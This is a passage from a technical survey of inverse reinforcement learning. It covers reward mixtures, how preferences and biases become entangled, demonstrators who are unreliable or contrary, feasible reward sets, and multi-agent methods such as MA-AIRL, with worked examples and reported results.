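The last test used recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These phases are recognisable, but they could be steps towards one goal, such as moving a cup, rather than separate tasks.

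*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) studied students who chose how to work through problems in a computer tutor for probability. Using EM to group 53 demonstrations by reward predicted the students' choices better than other imitation methods and two reinforcement-learning policies. A further method, THEMES, which also lets the reward change during a record, outperformed the alternatives on one educational dataset and three clinical ones. Better predictions show that the extra groups capture something about how people decide, but the groups could differ in skill as easily as in goals.

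### Choosing the number of groups

Adding groups to a mixture model always lets it fit its own data at least as well, so an analyst needs another criterion for choosing the number of groups. One option is to fit the model with different numbers of groups and compare how well each version predicts demonstrations left out of the fitting. The analyst should leave out all of a person's demonstrations together, because otherwise the model may predict well just because it has learned that person's habits.

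Another option, which Zhu and colleagues used for the storks, is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log n,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data, $p$ is the number of fitted parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. The analyst picks the model with the lowest value. Suppose each extra group adds ten reward weights and one share, and there are 140 trajectories. The penalty rises by $11\times\log 140$, or about 54, so the extra group is worthwhile only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 27.

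Neither criterion can tell whether an extra group is a new reward or a correction for a mistake in the model. If the model leaves out the weather, for example, a "rainy day" group will predict better. With enough data, both criteria may keep adding groups of this kind. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, the held-out scores rose with every added reward. They describe the gains for the mice as levelling off from four rewards, and found no levelling off for the robot arm:

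| Number of rewards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Robot arm | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

They chose three rewards for the mice because the labyrinth had two obvious goals, and they interpreted the levelling off in scores as a sign that those two goals plus exploration captured the main behaviour. SWIRL's main results also used three. They chose four for the robot arm because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. These choices make the results easier to interpret, but the mouse scores still improved after three rewards, so the choice of three is weak evidence that mice have exactly three goals.

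The best evidence comes from information the algorithm did not use, such as the storks' ages. A transport authority could ask a few hundred passengers why they travel and what they dislike about the journey, then check whether people in the same group give similar answers.

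## Separating what demonstrators want from their mistakes

People often repeat the same mistake. Suppose a commuter always takes the bus because she underestimates how long it sits in traffic. A soft-optimal model allows only for random mistakes, so fitting one to her choices gives the bus a higher reward, and a machine acting on that reward would keep putting her on the slow bus. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An analyst who blames the wrong bias, such as a preference for immediate rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

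### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, her reward function $R$ and her *planner* $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skills and biases. The analyst observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. If a perfect planner with reward $R$ fits a person's behaviour, so does a planner with reward $-R$ that always does the worst thing possible. Any reward function fits if the analyst may choose the planner freely. A machine can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy, because whatever policy it adopts, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

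The perverse planner with $-R$ behaves exactly like the perfect planner with $R$ in every environment, so observing behaviour in more environments cannot distinguish them. In contrast, observations in suitable environments can remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a less contrived case, set in a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is sensible under either one, given the belief that goes with it.

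### Preferring the simplest explanation

The perverse planner looks like the kind of explanation that a preference for simplicity should exclude. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for any pair that fits is also, with a short addition, a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to that limit:

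- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for every other action;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for each observed action and 0 for every other action.

A sensible pair of planner and reward probably needs a longer program, because the program has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair needs a longer program, but they do not prove it. Their result about opposite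 rewards doesn't depend on this claim, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few characters to a program. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and some language gives the sensible pair a very short description, but an analyst would need to know the sensible pair to choose that language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above but admit others that use one trick in half the states and another in the rest.

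A more promising reply is that biases are good uses of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved, which would make some planners more probable than others. Armstrong and Mindermann object that using this idea is extremely hard in practice and requires assuming that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

The most natural reply is that people work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. Their argument therefore allows preferences to be inferred, provided the analyst adds such an assumption. Soft-optimality is one example, though it is too strong for people with systematic biases.

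### Learning the planner across tasks

Observing a person in several tasks helps separate what they want from their mistakes if they plan in the same way in all of them. For example, a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward would act the same way after a timetable change that leaves the reward unchanged, so a commuter who re-routes rules it out. But she does not rule out the perverse planner with the opposite reward, which would re-route exactly as she does, so something else has to determine the sign of the reward.

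Shah and colleagues tested two such anchors. The first is a set of tasks in which the analyst already knows the person's reward, so her behaviour there reveals her biases. The second is an assumption that she is close to optimal. They simulated twelve demonstrators, made up of six agents and a noisy version of each, on random 14×14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Of the six agents, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome, one underestimated it, and two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Only one of these last two foresaw its own temptations.

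The planner was a neural network that took a grid and a reward function and returned a policy. With the first anchor, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour in another 1,000. With the second, they trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the unknown rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies. They scored each inferred reward by planning for it and measuring how much true reward the plan earned.

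| How the network learned to plan | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Imitated an optimal agent, then fixed | 67.0% |
| Imitated a Boltzmann-rational agent, then fixed | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started as optimal, then adjusted | 86.4% |
| Learned with no anchor | 2.6% |

Without an anchor, the method inferred an almost worthless reward, even though it predicted behaviour better. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62% for the method that had known rewards. Choosing between the methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one with the worse reward.

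Learning the planner clearly improved on both fixed assumptions only for the two demonstrators that gave too much weight to immediate rewards. When these demonstrators were noisy, the method given known rewards scored about 99% for both, compared with 77% and 75% under the Boltzmann assumption. For the other four noisy demonstrators, the two methods scored within five points of each other. Much of the higher average therefore seems to come from learning how noisy each demonstrator was.

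The neural network was also a poor planner. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact algorithm assumed near-optimal behaviour, yet it beat both learned planners for all six demonstrators without noise, five of which were biased. It failed for some noisy demonstrators, scoring 9% for two of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that practical methods would need to combine learning from data with some knowledge of human biases.

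They also point out that a shared planner across tasks is a strong assumption, because people use different rules of thumb for different jobs. Someone who plans her commute well may plan her savings badly. Knowing her rewards in one kind of task is then little help in working out her mistakes in another.

### Two people who disagree

The same problem of direction appears when several people share a reward function but differ in reliability. Suppose two people compare option A with option B many times. The first picks A 73% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time. A simple model gives person $k$ a reliability $\alpha_k$ and sets

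$$P(\text{person }k\text{ picks A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k\,(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

A positive $\alpha_k$ means that the person tends to pick the better option, zero means that she picks at random, and a negative value means that she tends to pick the worse one. Two explanations fit perfectly:

| | $R_A-R_B$ | First person's $\alpha$ | Second person's $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 1 | −1 |
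| B is better | −1 | −1 | 1 |

More choices by the same two people will not help, because the model depends only on the product of reliability and reward difference. Assuming that everyone does better than chance rules out both explanations, so the analyst would have to conclude that the two people want different things, which may well be true.

A third person who usually picks A makes A more likely to be the better option only if the analyst thinks that contrary people are rare. If each person has an independent 10% chance of being contrary, the odds that A is better are $0.9^2\times0.1$ to $0.1^2\times0.9$, or 9 to 1. With six people favouring A and four favouring B, the odds are 81 to 1. But this calculation fails when people share a mistake. If all six misread the same confusing timetable, their choices should count as little more than one person's.

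A comparison with a known answer is a better anchor. If the analyst is sure that everyone prefers a free ticket to an identical one that costs £5, each person's answer shows whether her reliability is positive or negative. This works as long as she is as reliable on the other questions as on this one.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use an anchor of a different kind. They study people who compare answers from language models, and write a person's reliability as

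$$\sigma(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma^{\top}\psi(x),$$

where $x$ describes the person, $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions, and the weights $\gamma$ are unknown. Suppose $\psi_0$ is 1 for everybody and $\psi$ is 1 only for new recruits. Experienced raters then have a reliability of 1 by assumption, and new recruits have $1+\gamma$, which may be negative. Fixing the experienced raters' reliability fixes the direction and scale of the reward. If the experienced raters are in fact the contrary ones, the method returns the reward upside down.

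### Estimating each person's reliability

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) infers a reward that all demonstrators share while estimating how expert each one is, so that better demonstrators have more influence. It builds on an imitation method that ignored the environment's dynamics and treated weak demonstrators as noisy versions of experts.

Someone who reliably picks the worse option reveals which one is better, so giving them less influence throws away useful information. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) therefore allow reliability, which they call *trust*, to be negative. Their data are comparisons between pairs of trajectories, so they replace $R_A$ and $R_B$ in the formula above with the trajectories' total rewards.

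They prove that the frequency of each answer determines only the product of a person's trust and the difference in reward. If two people compare the same pair of trajectories and the rewards differ, dividing one person's product by the other's gives the ratio of their trust values. For example, if the first two people's products are 1 and −1, and a third person picks A 88% of the time, her product is 2, so her trust is twice the first person's and −2 times the second's.

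When overlapping comparisons link all the people with non-zero trust, and their comparisons link all the trajectories, the only freedom left is

$$R'=aR+b,\qquad \alpha_k'=\alpha_k/a,$$

for some non-zero $a$ and any $b$. Setting the largest trust value to 1 in absolute terms leaves $a=1$ or $a=-1$. In the example, either A is better by 2 and the three people's trust values are 0.5, −0.5 and 1, or B is better by 2 and all three signs are reversed. The constant $b$ is harmless, but the wrong sign makes a machine pursue the worst outcomes.

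The algorithm chooses the sign by majority. It starts with a reward of zero for every trajectory and the same positive trust for everyone, so the first update pushes the reward in the direction that most answers favour. People who agree with that direction then gain trust, and people who consistently oppose it end up with negative trust. The algorithm found the right sign in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable people and one contrary person, but the wrong sign in every run with one reliable person and three contrary ones. When the reward started from large random values instead of zero, the success rate with three reliable people fell to 36%, because the trust values adapted to an arbitrary direction before the majority had any effect.

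Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots on rewards learned from three reliable annotators and one contrary one. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as the best competitor. In a walking task with two reliable and three random annotators, making one of the random ones contrary raised the score from 263 to 533 after 500 comparisons, but the advantage was gone by 3,000.

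The identification proof does not cover the robot experiments, because each annotator compared different pairs of trajectories. A shared neural network for the reward still connects their answers, but it does not guarantee identification. The annotators were also all simulated and shared one true reward. Among real people, a minority who consistently disagree with the rest may have different values, and flipping their answers would count their sincere preferences as evidence for the opposite.

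### What a known loss reveals

A demonstrator's mistakes can reveal more about what it wants than perfect behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't show which one is larger. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An analyst who knows that the agent is over-optimistic therefore learns more from its behaviour than from the rational agent's.

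The analyst may not need to know the bias. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the analyst observes one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, and knows a limit $\xi_i$ on how much value each weaker one loses. They then ask which reward functions remain possible, a collection called the *feasible reward set*.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. At one station, the optimal commuter takes the train and a weaker one takes the bus. Afterwards they behave identically. The optimal commuter's choice shows only that the train is better by something between 0 and 1. If the analyst knows that the weaker commuter loses at most 0.2, the train is better by at most 0.2.

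In general, let $\zeta(s,a)$ be how much worse action $a$ is than the optimal choice in state $s$. Each weaker demonstrator adds the constraint

$$\sum_s d_i(s)\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\zeta(s,a)\le\xi_i,$$

where $d_i(s)$ is the expected discounted number of times she visits state $s$. The constraint holds for every starting state, and the sum covers only actions that the optimal demonstrator never takes. So a mistake that a good demonstrator makes often can't be very costly. A rare mistake tells the analyst much less. If the weaker commuter takes the bus on one visit in ten, the limit on the train's advantage rises from 0.2 to 2, which adds nothing because the advantage cannot exceed 1. A demonstrator who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds nothing either. None of these constraints removes potential shaping.

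Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the narrower set is, in the worst case, at least as hard as learning from the optimal demonstrator alone, and that it can need many more observations when the weaker demonstrators' choices are highly random.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the optimal demonstrator and keep the known limits. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the limit on her loss. A reward function $r$ stays in the feasible set if there is a function $v$ that satisfies

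$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for all }k,$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The first condition makes $v$ at least as large as the best achievable value. The second limits the gap between that value and what each demonstrator earned. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so standard software can search the set.

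A small example shows how imperfect people can correct one another. Three commuters start equally often from each of three stations, and at every station the train is better than the bus by 1. Each commuter wrongly takes the bus at one station, a different one for each, and so loses 1/3 per trip on average. Under the opposite reward, with the bus better by 1 everywhere, each commuter would make two mistakes and lose 2/3, so a limit of 1/3 on each commuter's average loss rules this reward out. The same limit rules out a reward that favours the bus by 1 at just one station and the train by 1 at the others, because two of the commuters would then lose 2/3.

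A reward that is the same everywhere is still feasible. Kim and colleagues therefore fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, then select the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline policy. In the example, this rule recovers the true reward up to scale when the baseline chooses at random.

A new demonstrator narrows the set of possible rewards exactly when her loss under some reward still in the set would exceed her limit. Kim and colleagues also prove two results about how close the policy that is optimal under the true reward comes to being optimal under the remaining rewards. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are small. The second applies even if every demonstrator performs poorly, but each wrong reward must put at least one demonstrator's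 loss above her limit, and that limit must be close to her actual loss. In the commuter example, the opposite reward would have fitted if the analyst had set the limits at 2/3 instead of 1/3.

They tested the method on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that moved the agent to another square. In one test, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, a different one for each demonstrator. The figures below show how far the optimal policy falls short under the recovered reward, so lower is better.

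| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive, because at each portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators did not know what to do. Maximum-entropy IRL gives high rewards to what people do often, so it learned little from the rare correct choices. The feasible-set method probably succeeded because all the demonstrators were heading for the same final square, and the known dynamics can be used to work out which portals help someone get there. When decisions are unrelated, the method fails if most of them are mistakes. If each of the three commuters took the train at only one station, they would lose 2/3 under the true reward and 1/3 under its opposite,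 and the method would favour the bus. The maximum-entropy baseline also assumed that all the demonstrators were equally reliable, so the test does not compare the feasible set with methods that estimate reliability.

In a second experiment, a language model learned to evaluate answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five software tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With the feasible-set method, the model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

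Both feasible-set methods need limits that the demonstrations cannot supply, much as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's method needs a prior over the same quantity. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Poiani and colleagues have in mind cases like motor racing, where a company employs professionals, test drivers and trainees. Lap times could provide the limits, but only for drivers trying to be fast. A test driver deliberately saving her tyres would look less skilled than she is.

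## Fitting rewards to agents who respond to one another

When a driver yields to a merging car, she may be courteous or may expect the other driver not to stop. Single-agent IRL can't tell these explanations apart because it treats the other car as part of the environment.

Suppose two cars reach a merge and only one can go first. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) use the following payoffs for this version of the game of Chicken. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

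| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose each driver goes 10% of the time, independently of the other. If we fit a soft-optimal model with a temperature $\lambda$ of 1 to one driver's choices, yielding gets a reward 2.2 higher than going. The model fits perfectly, but it attributes her yielding to a preference for yielding, when she yielded because of what she expected the other driver to do. Its predictions hold as long as other drivers behave as before. But if she meets someone who always yields, it still predicts that she will yield 90% of the time, even though going would give her 1 and yielding 0.

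### Markov games and equilibria

A Markov game has a set of states and a set of actions for each of $N$ agents. When the agents choose actions $a_1,\dots,a_N$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, and agent $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$. Each agent tries to maximise its own total discounted reward. The merge is a *normal-form game*, the special case with a single decision.

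The analyst must also assume how the agents respond to one another. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, distinguish five versions of the two-player problem that differ only in this assumption.

The simplest assumption is that a *central planner* chooses everyone's actions to maximise a weighted sum of their rewards, as the traffic-signal controller of Natarajan and colleagues did. The game then becomes a single-agent problem with a very large set of actions. This assumption suits a team with a common goal but describes rivals poorly. With equal weights, a planner at the merge would aim only to avoid collisions, because the payoffs in each of the other three cells add up to zero.

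In a *Nash equilibrium*, the agents act independently and none could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This is a natural assumption for experienced agents with separate interests. The payoffs in the table give one equilibrium in which each driver goes 10% of the time, and two in which one driver always goes and the other always yields. But Nash equilibrium leaves no room for mistakes, so a single clearly bad choice in the records is enough to contradict it.

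A *correlated equilibrium* allows agents to coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light. Each agent sees its own instruction and cannot gain by disobeying it. A light that lets each driver go half the time produces such an equilibrium, and nobody crashes. An analyst who ignored the light and assumed independent choices would infer from the 50% rate that the penalty for a collision is only 2. One argument for assuming a correlated equilibrium is that agents do not need an actual signal to reach one, since several simple learning rules lead to correlated equilibria when agents play the same game repeatedly.

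A *quantal response equilibrium* applies the soft-optimal rule to every agent, with the value of each action averaged over what the others are likely to do. Agents therefore often make mistakes that lose little reward but rarely make ones that lose a lot, which is more realistic for people. If both drivers behave alike and $\lambda=1$, they each go 22% of the time and collide 5% of the time, compared with 1% under the Nash equilibrium in which both sometimes go. However, the analyst must know or fix the temperature.

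In a *leader–follower* model, one agent commits to an action and the other responds to it. The leader takes this response into account, so at the merge the leader goes and the follower yields. The model suits a driver who has visibly committed to a gap, or a company that sets prices before its customers choose. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) describes several recent methods with this structure, but they design a leader's incentives rather than infer them from behaviour.

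### The same behaviour under Nash and quantal response

The choice of equilibrium can change the inferred payoffs a great deal. Suppose the analyst knows every payoff at the merge except the cost of a collision, $c$, and observes that each driver goes with probability $p=0.1$. The expected gain from going instead of yielding is

$$\big[(1-p)\times1-pc\big]-\big[(1-p)\times0-p\times1\big]=1-pc.$$

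In a Nash equilibrium, a driver who sometimes goes and sometimes yields must be indifferent between the two. The gain is therefore zero and $c=10$. Under quantal response, a driver who goes only 10% of the time must expect to do worse by going, so

$$1-pc=\lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c=10+22\lambda.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the inferred cost of a collision is 32, more than three times as high as under Nash. Both models fit the observed 10% exactly, but they make different predictions:

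| Assumption | Inferred collision cost | How often she goes if the other driver always yields | How often each goes if going first is worth 2 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 | 100% | 18% |
| Quantal response, $\lambda=0.5$ | 21 | 88% | 13% |
| Quantal response, $\lambda=1$ | 32 | 73% | 12% |

A safety engineer who assumed Nash equilibrium would expect collisions in 3.3% of encounters after the change in the last column, while one who assumed quantal response with $\lambda=1$ would expect them in 1.5%. Observing the drivers under both conditions would help decide between the models.

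This calculation was possible only because the analyst knew the other payoffs. In general, one equilibrium fits many reward functions, as Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) show in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

How much each driver values the other's payoff is another unknown. If each driver adds half of the other's payoff to her own, a 10% rate of going in a Nash equilibrium implies a collision penalty of 3.3, so the analyst cannot tell courteous drivers from selfish drivers who fear collisions more. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer each agent's own reward separately from its altruism. This would let a designer keep the agent's own reward and choose a different level of altruism.

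All these equilibria also assume that each agent correctly anticipates how the others will behave. A driver new to a city may yield because she wrongly believes that local drivers never stop. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) relaxes part of this assumption for teams. In its model, team members don't know one another's goals at the start, but infer them from behaviour and adapt while they work.

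### Matching regret

Solving for an equilibrium takes a lot of computation, and an IRL algorithm might have to do it again for every candidate reward. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) avoids this by working with *regret*, the amount an agent would gain on average by changing its behaviour in a specified way.

Suppose a traffic light signals a driver to yield whenever the other driver has a green light. If she went instead, her reward would be −10 rather than −1, so her regret for not going is −9. A positive regret would mean that she could do better by disobeying the signal. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent has a positive regret for any possible change of action.

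The method assumes that each agent's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights $w$. Let $\sigma$ be the observed frequencies of joint actions and $f$ a change to agent $i$'s behaviour, such as "go whenever the light says yield". The regret is

$$\operatorname{Regret}_f(\sigma\mid w)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(f(a_i),a_{-i}\mid w)-u_i(a_i,a_{-i}\mid w)\big],$$

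where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Because $w$ is unknown, Waugh and colleagues require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under *every* possible $w$, where the regret of a behaviour means the largest regret for any change. They prove that this infinite list of conditions is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints. For each change, the predicted regret, written as a list of features, must be a weighted average of the observed ones.

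Many predictions satisfy these constraints, and the method chooses the one with the greatest entropy. That prediction has the form

$$\hat\sigma(a)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_f \operatorname{Regret}_f(a\mid\theta_f)\Big),$$

so joint actions that would leave agents wishing they had acted differently become less likely. The $\theta_f$ play the role of payoff weights, but there is a separate set for each change, so they don't amount to one reward function. If the observed behaviour is close to a correlated equilibrium under the agents' true payoffs, the prediction is close to one too, even though the analyst never learns those payoffs.

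The extended version of the work, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), tests the method on seven simulated drivers who each choose one of four routes home. There are 16,384 possible outcomes, but the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting outcomes became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations. This fits the theory, in which the number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible changes in behaviour.

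They then changed the game by adding a road, a driver or roadworks, or by making fuel economy more important. In all four cases, the method predicted the new behaviour better than logistic regression on the same features. The biggest improvement was for the new road, where the prediction error (log loss) was 3.09 instead of 4.18. A perfect model of the drivers would have scored about 2.7. The simulated drivers coordinated to maximise their total welfare. The method did not assume this, so it worked reasonably well even with an incomplete account of their behaviour.

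### One single-agent problem per player

Fu and colleagues avoid solving the game in a different way. If every other agent's policy is fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent environment, with dynamics

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s).$$

This method therefore estimates each agent's policy from the demonstrations, then runs single-agent IRL once for each agent, holding the other agents' estimated policies fixed. It does not need to compute an equilibrium, and it works when the game has several equilibria.

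They prove that the observed behaviour is an approximate equilibrium of the recovered rewards. In a normal-form game, the behaviour that the method learns is also an approximate equilibrium under the agents' true rewards. This second guarantee does not extend to general Markov games, because one agent's actions can change the states that the others face. The effect of errors in the estimated policies grows in proportion to the number of agents and to the square of the effective time horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

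In a simulated chase, one agent tried to reach a landmark and another tried to push it away. Under the learned policies, neither agent could gain much by changing only its own behaviour. The largest possible gain was 0.07 on average, compared with 0.01 for the experts and 41 for random policies. The learned policies were therefore close to equilibrium, but they did not produce the same outcome as the experts. The agent heading for the landmark earned −6.5 on average, compared with −3.8 for the expert.

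The method's main weakness is the one in the opening example. Fu and colleagues applied it to Chicken with demonstrations in which the first driver always yielded and the second always went. It gave the first driver a reward of 0.26 for yielding and −0.25 for going, and the second driver −0.23 for yielding and 0.27 for going. Neither driver's reward depended on what the other did. These rewards explain the demonstrations perfectly, but the inferred game contains no conflict, so the first driver would still yield if the second became cautious.

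An analyst who knows the rules of the game can avoid this mistake. Fu and colleagues simulated a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. They inferred one bidder's reward from an auction with three strong rivals, then replaced the rivals with weaker ones. Against the new rivals, a bidder with the true reward earned 0.464. A bidder using a reward learned by a neural network earned 0.366, slightly less than the 0.386 from copying the original bidding strategy. When the method was given the auction rules, which determine how rivals' bids affect the payoff, it had to learn only how much the item was worth to the bidder. A bidder using that reward earned 0.458.

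### Multi-agent adversarial IRL

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extends adversarial IRL to Markov games, for large environments with unknown dynamics. Its method, MA-AIRL, fits rewards by likelihood, so it needs a formula for each action's probability given the rewards. Nash and quantal response equilibria define these probabilities only indirectly, as solutions to a set of equations.

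#### The stochastic best-response equilibrium

MA-AIRL therefore uses a new concept, the *logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium*. Imagine that the agents first pick provisional actions and then revise them in turn. Each agent sees the others' current picks and chooses a new action with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r_i(a_i,a_{-i})}{\lambda}\right).$$

The equilibrium is the set of frequencies that the joint actions settle into after many rounds. In a game with several steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, using long-run value instead of immediate reward.

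At the merge, with a collision cost of 10 and $\lambda=1$, a driver goes 73% of the time if the other is currently yielding and almost never if the other is going. In the long run, each driver goes alone 42% of the time, both yield 16% of the time, and they collide about once in 19,000 encounters. Under quantal response, with the same payoffs, they collide once in 20 encounters. The difference arises because each driver now responds to what the other is currently doing, not just to how often the other usually goes. That assumption is reasonable for drivers who can see each other, but less so for companies that submit sealed bids.

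#### Pseudolikelihood

There is usually no simple formula for the settled frequencies, so the method replaces them with the *pseudolikelihood*,

$$\prod_{i}\pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s).$$

The pseudolikelihood multiplies each agent's probability of its own action, given the actions the others took. If one driver goes and the other yields, the pseudolikelihood is about 0.73, while the true joint probability is 0.42. With enough demonstrations, maximising the pseudolikelihood still leads to the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood. The proof assumes that all the demonstrations come from one equilibrium of this kind.

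#### One discriminator per agent

In practice, MA-AIRL gives every agent its own discriminator and policy. The current policies all run together in a simulator, and each agent's discriminator and policy then train against each other as in single-agent adversarial IRL. The function $f_i$ inside agent $i$'s discriminator combines a reward with a shaping term:

$$f_i=g_i(s,a_i)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

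The function $g_i$ is the recovered reward. The terms in $h_i$ have the form of potential shaping and can absorb value that depends only on the state, so that less of it ends up in $g_i$. Because $g_i$ in this form depends only on the state and the agent's own action, it can represent a reaction to another agent only when the state shows what that agent is doing, for example through its position and speed.

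#### Results from 2019

The main comparison was with MA-GAIL, an imitation method that Jiaming Song and colleagues introduced in 2018. It also trains one discriminator per agent, but does not build a reward function into it. As the policies approach the experts', the discriminators' outputs tend towards 0.5 for every input, which is useless as a reward.

The demonstrations were 200 episodes from expert agents trained on known rewards. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, MA-AIRL's policies earned an average return of −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL, −43.2 for the experts and −391 for random actions. In a second cooperative task, where one agent told another where to go, both methods nearly matched the experts. In a competitive chase, the average linear correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL.

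In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce MA-AIRL's results on recovering the reward, though they note that differences between the implementations may be responsible. They also found that new agents could learn expert behaviour from rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones. A successful policy is therefore weak evidence that the method has recovered the agents' true rewards, and the correlations reported for MA-AIRL in 2019 need support from more than one implementation.

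### More agents

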